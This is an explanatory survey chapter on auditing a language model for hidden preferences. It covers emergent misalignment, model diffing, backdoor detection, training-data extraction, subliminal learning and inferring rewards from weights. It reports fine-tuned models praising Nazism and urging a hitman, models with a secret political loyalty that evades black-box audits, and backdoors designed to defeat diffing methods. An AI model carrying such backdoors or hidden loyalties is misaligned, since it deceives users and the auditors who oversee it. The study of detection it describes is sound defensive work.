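Fine-tuning can have much larger side effects than one would expect from the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers had not intended, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

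Control models trained in nearly the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Because the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responded to the intent the examples implied. An assistant that slips a flaw into a user's program without warning is malicious, and the model seems to have learned to be malicious more generally.

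Betley and colleagues also found misalignment when they trained a base model on the insecure code. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that safety training set up the effect by teaching models what misaligned behaviour looks like. However, the base model answered every question with code, so they had to put the questions inside a programming task, where it is harder to tell misalignment from insecure code.

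*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations that are linked to its persona and existed before fine-tuning. When the experimenters removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the model's activations made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

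So the original model could already represent a malicious character, and fine-tuning activated it. Fine-tuning did not reveal GPT-4o's true values, though, since GPT-4o gave none of these answers when the researchers asked it the same questions before fine-tuning. The results of fine-tuning are better evidence of a model's abilities than of its preferences.

### How firmly a model holds its values

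Emergent misalignment shows that a tendency can be stable across thousands of prompts and still change after a small amount of training. The 6,000 coding examples are a tiny addition to the trillions of tokens in a modern pretraining set. An audit therefore measures the values of one particular set of weights. A favorable audit of K3 is little evidence about a fine-tuned copy, even one trained for a task that seems unrelated to values. Yoshida and colleagues cite studies in which harmless-looking training data made models more sycophantic or less willing to admit the limits of their knowledge.

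The change was partial, since four-fifths of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the test questions were not misaligned. Betley and colleagues also cite work in which training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different field. In the same work, insecure examples had to make up at least 75% of the training data to cause misalignment.

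How quickly a model recovers is less clear. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The original recovery may partly have been the model learning to write longer answers.

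The measured rates also depend on how researchers test for misalignment. Usually another model scores each answer, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge model or the threshold can substantially change the result for identical answers. The usual method also fails to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so the paper's benchmark pairs every harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one and measures ability alongside misalignment. According to the paper, it is still unsettled why narrow training has such broad effects.

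If the company fine-tunes K3 on its old procurement memos, it should repeat the supplier test afterwards and include questions in the same format as the memos, because Betley and colleagues found that misalignment was stronger when a question resembled the training data. Some of their models seemed normal when asked ordinary questions and gave misaligned answers only when they had to format their replies as Python code.

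### Comparing weights

After fine-tuning, the company would have both versions of K3 and could look for differences between them. Researchers call this model diffing. It works for any pair of related models, so an auditor can also compare someone else's fine-tuned model with the public model it came from.

The simplest comparison subtracts one set of weights from the other. For a matrix *W*, this gives

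Δ*W* = *W*(new) − *W*(old)

The result has as many numbers as the original matrix, and reading them one by one is hopeless. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites them as a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like a rule that training has added. When the matrix receives an input *m*, the first part adds the vector *σ*₁(*v*₁·*m*)*u*₁ to the output. The product *v*₁·*m* measures how well the input matches the pattern *v*₁, *u*₁ is the direction added when the input matches, and *σ*₁ is the strength. Narrow fine-tuning usually makes a few large changes, so the first few parts may be enough to show what the model learned.

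*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a method called Watch the Weights that uses these directions to detect unusual activity in a model. It records how closely the model's activations normally match each direction, then flags any prompt that produces an unusually strong match. This is useful for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a code word or a topic. In the tests the paper cites, the method flagged up to 100% of prompts containing a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. But it can detect a backdoor only once somebody sends a prompt with the trigger.

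Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translate each direction *u* into words, using the logit lens or versions of the Jacobian lens. This requires no suspicious prompt. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model bring up whales whenever a user asks about classical music. The best version of the method listed a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 test settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice that "whale" was odd among the tokens listed for every direction at every layer.

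The same study shows why a control matters here too. The researchers also used the patterns *v*, which describe what the new model responds to, to search for the triggers. The true trigger often ranked first or second among all the tokens in the vocabulary, but it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. The method had found text that the model had learned to recognise, whether or not that text triggered harmful behaviour.

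Someone who knows how an auditor will compare two models can also design a backdoor to avoid detection. Each method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested failed against at least one such attempt.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Another approach is to run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. Minder and colleagues do this with 10,000 passages of random web text, using only the first five tokens of each. For each position *j* they calculate the average difference

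*δⱼ* = mean( *hⱼ*(new) − *hⱼ*(old) )

The average difference often clearly shows the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the passages have nothing to do with it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning examples that consisted only of numbers. When the researchers translated its average difference into tokens, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began by offering "a cozy cat coffee".

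They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Using five prompts, the agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with both versions did so for 39%, using 50 prompts. The first agent also gave a largely correct and specific description of 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

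Minder and colleagues believe that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by shifting its activations slightly toward cakes, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction *δ* with the base model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary text for two of the three models.

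For the same reason, the method fails when the training examples are varied. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning examples with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer identify the topic on average. Training a base model on many kinds of examples to be a general chat assistant also left few or no readable traces. The 91% figure therefore applies to models trained intensively on one subject. We can infer little from it about whether the method would detect a company's slight favouritism spread through millions of varied examples.

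A crosscoder, a more elaborate way to compare activations, resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns a single dictionary for both models. Each concept in the dictionary has one direction for the old model and another for the new. If the new model's direction is long and the old model's is close to zero, the concept appears to belong to the new model alone. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because those effects contribute little to the overall activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models. On ten fine-tuned models, this method found directions that changed the planted behaviour when the researchers steered with them.

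Its results were about as good as Minder and colleagues' simple subtraction, but it needed roughly 200 million tokens of training text. The dictionary can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a concept may look unique to one model partly because of how the crosscoder was trained. It is therefore sensible to run a steering test before concluding that fine-tuning has created something new.

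### Comparing output probabilities

Two models can also differ in the scores they give to each possible next token. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the old model's logit for each token *v* from the new one's after the same text *x*:

Δ*ᵛ*(*x*) = *ℓᵛ*(new) − *ℓᵛ*(old)

They then count how often each token is among those with the largest increases. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose someone has fine-tuned a model to favour a supplier called Acme, and the vocabulary has only four tokens. An auditor runs both versions on three unrelated bits of text and obtains these differences:

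| Next token | "The weather in March was" | "She opened the" | "In 1987 the team" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| door | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| won | −0.1 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Acme | +2.0 | +1.7 | +1.9 |

"Acme" has the largest increase in two of the three columns and the token "won" has the largest in the other, so "Acme" ranks first with a count of 2. Ordinary sampling would almost never reveal this. Suppose the old model's logits in the first column were 9.0 for "cold", 2.0 for "door" and 1.0 for each of the others. The probability of "Acme" would then have risen from about 0.03% to 0.22%, and both models would almost always have continued with "cold".

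Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and the 100 largest increases at each position. They tried this on the open copy of the model that exploits reward models. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements, and they could connect tokens to at least a third of the 52 planted habits. Various spellings of "AI" also ranked near the top, which hints at the habits' shared subject.

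The researchers made these connections with the full list of habits in front of them. "Chocolate" is a good clue that a model adds chocolate to recipes, but an auditor who saw only "aluminum", "iron" and "calcium" would have to experiment before discovering that the model tends to quote atomic numbers. The choice of text also matters, because the researchers found a habit of mentioning colours in Spanish answers only when they ran the models on Spanish or multilingual text.

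Diff Mining worked better than activation differences at every mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text tested, including mixtures with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found it as good as any other method on their standard backdoors. It doesn't use the models' internals, but it needs the logits for every token, which most closed services do not provide. Both models must also divide text into the same tokens. With some training methods, comparing the two models' probabilities also gives some information about the reward.

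### Comparing answers

To find many differences, an auditor doesn't need logits either. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models and had a language model list the differences between their answers. They grouped similar differences, turned each group into a claim, such as "one model gives more dangerous advice", and checked the claims on 500 new prompts. For comparison, they tried a method that feeds the answers to a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for concepts that appear more often in one model's answers.

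The plain method was about as accurate as the one with the sparse autoencoder, and its descriptions were more useful. It found that a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, while the other method found more vertical bars and hyphens. The researchers confirmed the change by counting the answers with tables, whose share had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Any customer can make this kind of comparison, even though Gemini's weights are closed.

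Both methods worked from the text of the answers, so their similar scores don't show that reading the compared models' activations is useless. One test used a copy of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method discovered this. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought out the assumption, and even those rarely did. The methods reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the training.

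An auditor should start by comparing the two models' answers, because this takes little effort and produces claims anyone can check. Comparing the weights becomes more useful when fine-tuning has made a change that rarely affects what the model writes.

### What a comparison needs

Every kind of model diffing requires a suitable earlier version. If Moonshot AI has not released the base model behind K3, an outsider has no base model to compare with K3. Even a published base model may not be a clean starting point, since developers now often include assistant-style text in the last part of pretraining. Any tendency learned from that text would be in both versions.

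Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common. Suppose K3 favours a supplier because the supplier's advertising was common on the web pages used in pretraining. The base model would favour the supplier too, so the difference between the models would contain little or no sign of the preference. The company could find the preference more easily by swapping the suppliers' names in its bids.

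If the lean came from post-training, the difference between the two models would include it, along with every other change that turned the base model into a useful assistant. Minder and colleagues could still detect narrow fine-tuning when they compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model instead of the chat model, because the narrow training left a much stronger trace than the general training. A mild preference acquired during general training would not stand out in this way.

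Model diffing is therefore most helpful when someone has made a small, concentrated change to a model that is already public. If a consultancy offers the company a version of K3 fine-tuned for procurement, the company can compare it with Moonshot AI's release. If a supplier's name is among the tokens with the largest increases, the company has a good reason to run the supplier test on both versions.

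## What the weights reveal about the training data

If Kimi K3 does favour a supplier, the company will want to know why. Without K3's training data, it would have to work backwards from the weights. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that nothing in a model's weights links back to the data used to train it. Researchers can still recover some of that data, because models store parts of it almost word for word.

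### Why models keep some data and lose most of it

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of information that a model gains from its training data. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset, such as the exact wording of one supplier's brochure. Generalisation is information about the process that produced the data, such as how brochures are usually written. In experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the capacity to memorise was about 3.6 bits per weight. The models memorised until they reached this capacity. When trained on more data than that, they memorised less and generalised more.

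At this rate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold

8 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3.6 gigabytes

FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes, about 12,000 times as much. Even compressed, the text would still be far larger. Nobody has shown that the figure holds for a model of K3's size, but if it did, K3 could store about 1.3 terabytes.

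Post-training data matter most for a model's values and are probably easier to recover from the weights than pretraining data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that a fine-tuning set often takes up less than a gigabyte, so a large model could easily memorise all of it.

The usual test for memorisation gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a finer version that measures the probability of the exact continuation. Anyone with the weights can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens:

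*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

If a model gives each of the next 50 tokens in a passage a probability of 0.98, it will produce all 50 about 36% of the time. At 0.5 per token, the chance is about one in a quadrillion. So if a model often completes a long, distinctive passage, that passage was almost certainly in its training data.

The company could try this with a supplier's brochure. If K3 finishes a paragraph word for word, the brochure or a copy of it was in the training data. That would not show that the brochure caused the lean, since K3 might recite a competitor's brochure just as well. The test also works only on text that the company already has.

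### Sampling the post-training data

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for post-training examples without already having any. Many models are first trained on the chat template's special markers during post-training, so the researchers reasoned that a model given only those markers would produce text like its post-training data. They prompted OLMo 2 13B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the start-of-text token and the marker that opens a user's turn, then let it continue. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent used much the same method to make models write the user's messages.

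Barbero and colleagues then looked for the closest match to each output among the 939,000 examples used in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning. They first compared the texts character by character. Almost none of 100,000 outputs reached a similarity of 0.9, a common threshold for calling a text memorised.

Next the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector of length 1 and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors are identical. In one case OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question with the same equation, correct answer and working as a real training example, but with different wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, and the character similarity was 0.699. Using an embedding similarity of 0.95 as the threshold for memorisation, the researchers estimate that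 character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the memorised data.

Some of these matches may reflect generalisation, because a model that has learned what school algebra questions look like will write new ones that resemble those in its training data. Barbero and colleagues accept this. They count a text as a match if it has the same meaning as a training example, and they mainly want to know whether a competitor could copy a model's skills. To test that, they fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the real data, but scored 50% on following instructions, compared with 66% for the other model.

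Loose matching is less suitable for studying values. It could count two training examples as near-duplicates when they differ only in which supplier the assistant recommends, and the supplier's name is the one detail the company needs.

The method also worked on reinforcement-learning data, which is more surprising because rewarding a model's answers doesn't obviously teach it the questions. Barbero and colleagues took 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public mathematics problems, and found that some samples reproduced the problems word for word. The model's probability of generating some training questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before reinforcement learning to 10⁻⁵ afterwards, and the researchers do not know why.

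They could confirm these matches only because both models' post-training data are public. When they sampled Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, it produced a convincing request for help with a Python error, but they could say only that this looked like a training example. The company would have the same problem with K3. Even if it generated a million user messages and answers, it couldn't tell which were copied from the training data and which were new.

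The samples could still give the company ideas for tests. If one supplier came up in them far more often than its competitors, the company should include more bids involving that supplier in its tests.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text better after training on it. Repetitive or simple text is easy to predict anyway, so a method called Zlib also accounts for how much a compression program can shrink the text.

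Some early results were impressive because the training examples were older than the comparison examples. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training examples and articles from after 2023 as the comparison. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-counting classifier that caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging only 5% of the newer ones. The classifier had learned to tell old articles from new ones without using the language model.

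For a fairer test, they took a saved copy of Pythia, an open model, from partway through training. They tested whether six methods could distinguish text the model had already seen from text that came later in the same shuffled dataset. None did significantly better than guessing at any of five model sizes. They mention a stronger method that can succeed, but it requires pretraining many other models for comparison, which rules it out for nearly anyone investigating a model as large as K3.

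*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results. The study tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using training and comparison texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best methods scored 0.68 on average, where guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the average score of the eight more effective methods on some types of data.

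| Training data | Stage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 0.50 |
| Web pages | Pretraining | 0.62 |
| Set of school mathematics problems | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| Real users' chats, with answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.62 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Preference training | 0.50 |
| Mathematics problems with worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 |

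This pattern is discouraging for anyone studying values, because the methods do best on mathematics problems, which probably contain little about what a model favours, and no better than guessing on preference pairs, which directly teach a model to favour one answer over another. Larger models may not help much. The average score for methods that need no labelled examples rose by only 0.01 between models with 13 billion weights and models with 32 billion. Detectors trained on labelled examples didn't beat the best simple method, and they did worse on types of text they had not seen.

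A score of 0.68 is too low to support an accusation. Suppose the company checks 10,000 documents about suppliers, and Moonshot AI used 100 of them. If the scores of the used and unused documents follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unused documents will catch about 16% of the used ones. The company would correctly flag about 16 documents and wrongly flag about 495.

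### Choosing substitute data

Morris and colleagues tried to find public data that would have much the same effect on a model as the missing data. Their method, SELECT, needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which they write as *θ*₀ and *θ*_f. For each document *x* in a large public collection, it calculates *g*(*x*), the small change in the weights that training on that document would cause. It then looks for a set of documents *B* that makes this sum as large as possible:

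Σ *g*(*x*) · (*θ*_f − *θ*₀), summed over every *x* in *B*

The product is large when a document would push the weights in the direction fine-tuning moved them. SELECT adds documents one at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores gave sets of near-identical texts that trained worse models than a random selection did.

The researchers tested SELECT on a small model, GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned to sort news stories into four categories. They used SELECT to pick 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label them, and trained a fresh copy on the labeled passages. The copy's accuracy was 80%, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. On a task with 14 categories, accuracy was only 60%, compared with 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data. SELECT also worked on Llama models with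 1 and 3 billion weights.

However, the chosen passages were hardly more like the real data than random ones were. In the news test, Morris and colleagues' measure of the distance from the real data fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, it fell to about 0.69 when they replaced the chosen passages with real training examples. SELECT had found data that had a similar effect in training. If the company applied SELECT to a consultancy's fine-tuned version of K3 and it selected a supplier's press releases, the consultancy might still have used something quite different. Comparing the activations of K3 and the fine-tuned version, as Minder and colleagues did with other models, would probably be an easier way to find the fine-tuning topic.

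SELECT does better when the real data are in the public collection. But without K3's base model, the company could not use SELECT to study K3's post-training.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

If the company recovers a long, distinctive passage from K3, it knows the passage was in the training data. Failing to recover a passage is only very weak evidence that it was absent, because models don't memorize most of their training text. Suppose K3 would reproduce a certain training example once in a billion samples. The chance of seeing it in a million samples is 0.1%, but that example, along with thousands like it, could have affected K3's recommendations.

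Barbero and colleagues found that recovery can be uneven. Over a million samples, OLMo 2 came very close to reproducing some of its fine-tuning examples but did not come close to others. It was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones appeared earlier in training or if the data contained several versions of it. A handful of unusual examples that taught a model to favour someone would therefore be among the hardest to recover.

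The company might therefore be able to prove that Moonshot AI used a particular brochure, but it could never show that Moonshot AI had left one out. To show that, it would need the training data and a way to check that this was the data Moonshot AI really used.

### Reading the training data

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* gives some idea of how much the data would help. Its models secretly favoured one politician. When a user held extreme views that could benefit the politician, the models often encouraged the user to act on those views. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

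Auditors who didn't know which politician the models favoured never detected the loyalty with any of the five kinds of prompting, even when they knew what kind of conversation would bring it out. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. On three other models, whose harmful examples were mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary data, no technique worked in more than about 3% of attempts.

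The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of these three diluted datasets and rate how concerning each conversation was. The table shows how many of the conversations with the highest rating were planted.

| Planted share of the dataset | Conversations rated most concerning | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

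The percentages are very uncertain because the counts are small. With one planted conversation out of three, the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 79%. The monitor also missed many planted conversations. A sample of 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12, but only 5 received the top rating. Still, an auditor needs only one planted conversation to know what to look for, and this one would name the politician.

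A small sample of the training data revealed what questioning the models did not. The researchers tested no white-box tools, so the comparison doesn't show whether reading the models' activations would have worked.

The planted conversations were also easy for the monitor to spot, because an assistant encouraging violence would alarm any reader. A conversation in which an assistant recommends a slightly worse supplier would be harder to spot because it looks normal. Sampling works only when the planted examples are reasonably common. The paper cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, and a random sample of 100 documents from trillions of tokens would almost certainly contain none of them.

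### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Sometimes even reading every training example would not show what a model learned from them. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove any answer that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says cats.

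In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with animals and extended it to actors and politicians. One student trained on the output of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. A classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, and a person reading the numbers would be even less likely to spot the bias.

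The effect is real but unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and that Ministral 8B, one of the three models they tested, showed almost no effect. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt, close to its 9% before training. These results make subliminal learning a less likely explanation for a bias that K3 shows under many prompts.

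Traits usually pass from teacher to student only when both come from the same original model. This is partly reassuring about Apertus, whose developers had other companies' models rewrite some of its training answers. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training examples cover a wide range of subjects.

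Hu and colleagues also found a way to uncover the hidden trait by using the data and the weights together. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, then that prompt should make the teacher's answers easier to predict than any other prompt does. They therefore search for the system prompt *s* that minimises

*L*(*s*) = E[ −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) ]

where *x* is a question in the dataset, *y* is the teacher's answer, and *p* comes from the original model with its weights unchanged.

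Trying every possible prompt is impractical, so the SALVE method first puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and trains them to make the answers as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to write out its system prompt in words. SALVE builds this text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. GPT-5.4-mini never did, although it saw examples from the data and could propose prompts and see their scores. SALVE also worked on some datasets that had failed to pass the trait to a student model. It recovered traits from real preference data that researchers had selected to encourage flattery or misalignment, even though nobody had written the examples with those traits in mind.

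A SALVE-style search needs both the weights and the data, which is a good argument for releasing both. But the theory behind the search assumes that a system prompt produced the trait, and the main test involved simple traits such as loving cats. A slight preference for one supplier, spread across millions of answers from several models, would be much harder to recover.

A hidden trait can also reach a model without any text from a teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own outputs, which a judge model scored. The judge's hidden trait passed to the student through the scores. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference between the biased judge's scores and an ordinary judge's. They also detected no transfer when they built the same preference into a judge from different data or a different model. An auditor who had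 all the text the student trained on would still need the scores to find the cause.

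## What the weights reveal about the reward

Developers rarely publish the reward they used in reinforcement learning. With one common training method, an outsider could in principle calculate the reward by comparing the model's weights before and after training. This would help the company testing Kimi K3, because a reward that favoured one supplier would explain why the model favours that supplier.

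### Working back from behaviour to reward

A model trained on the reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. To limit this, many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood just before this stage. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

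E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − *β* · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The trained model gives that answer with probability π(*y*|*x*), and the reference model with probability π_ref(*y*|*x*). KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. *β* sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

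The best possible model for this objective is

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. To see why, call the right-hand side π\*. For a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten as *β* log *Z*(*x*) − *β* · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and KL is never negative, so the total is highest when KL is zero and π equals π\*.

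Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* · log( π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ) + *β* · log *Z*(*x*)

The first term depends on how much training changed the probability of the answer. The second is a problem, because calculating *Z*(*x*) would require the reward of every possible answer. But *Z*(*x*) is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the company compares two of them:

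*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) = *β* · [ log( π(*y*₁|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₁|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₂|*x*) ) ]

Suppose the reference model recommends Acme and its rival equally often when shown their two bids. After training, the model recommends Acme 88% of the time and the rival 12%. The two logarithms are log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 and log(0.12/0.5) = −1.43, which differ by 1.99. If *β* is 0.1, the reward for recommending Acme was 0.20 higher than for recommending the rival. If *β* is 0.5, it was 1.00 higher.

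A model that reasons before answering can reach the same recommendation through many different lines of reasoning. If the reward depended only on the recommendation, the equation also holds for the recommendations alone. The company can estimate their probabilities by sampling many answers.

Because *Z*(*x*) differs between prompts, the calculation can't show whether the developer valued a good procurement memo more than a good poem. If the developer had added ten points to the reward for every answer to one prompt, the trained model would be the same.

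### What the calculation requires

The company can measure on its own machine that the model now recommends Acme 88% of the time, but it also needs to know how the reference model behaved. The table shows three possible histories for this model, with *β* at 0.1.

| Acme's share before training | Acme's share after training | Implied reward for Acme over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | +0.20 |
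| 88% | 88% | 0 |
| 95% | 88% | −0.10 |

In the top row, the developer rewarded recommending Acme. In the middle row, the reward was neutral and the lean was already there. In the bottom row, the developer penalised recommending Acme, but not enough to remove the lean. All three models would treat the company's bids the same way, so K3's final weights alone can't show which history is true.

A published base model doesn't necessarily solve this. Developers often train on example answers between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a company that compared the final model with the base model would attribute the effects of those examples to the reward. The company needs the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. If the developer then trained on a second reward, the company also needs the checkpoint between the two stages. Even those checkpoints would not be enough for K2-Horizon's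 largest model, because the K2 Team merged five copies it had trained separately, and the result may not reflect any single reward.

Not knowing *β* is less serious, because a wrong value scales every gap in reward between answers by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The company could still learn that the reward favoured Acme, though not by how much.

The equation also assumes that training reached the best possible model. In practice, developers stop when they run out of time or money, or when the results are good enough. If training that would have reached 88% stopped at 70%, the calculation would give a gap of 0.085 instead of 0.20.

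The calculation does not reveal whether these assumptions hold. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the fact that, if the penalty simply favours varied answers, any model is optimal for a reward equal to *β* times the logarithm of its own probabilities. This is true even of a model that only ever copied examples. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this fact to extract a reward from models fine-tuned on example answers without any scores. The company could therefore put any two related weight files into the equation and get a plausible number, whether or not a reward contributed to the difference between them.

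### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even with the right checkpoints, different rewards can produce the same model. Suppose every training question has two possible answers, a long correct one and a short wrong one. One developer gives a point for accuracy and another gives a point for length. Every answer gets the same score from both, so if everything else is equal, the two developers end up with identical weights.

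The two rewards would differ on a short correct answer, but training never included one. The company can write such an answer and calculate how much training changed the model's probability of producing it. The result shows how the model generalised from its training examples, but not what score the developer would have given the answer.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general task of inferring a reward from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much an agent's behaviour can determine about its reward. The paper assumes that the observer knows the agent's behaviour perfectly in every situation, so the problem with the short correct answer adds to the limits it found.

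Their result for agents that choose better actions more often, according to an exponential rule like the one above, is fairly encouraging. Two rewards lead to the same behaviour only if they differ in one or both of two ways:

- **Moving points between steps.** A developer might give a model a bonus for opening a spreadsheet and take the bonus back when it closes the file. The total is unchanged, so the model has no reason to act differently.
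- **Moving points between chance outcomes.** A developer might give one point every time the model runs a search, or two points for the half of searches that find something. The average is the same.

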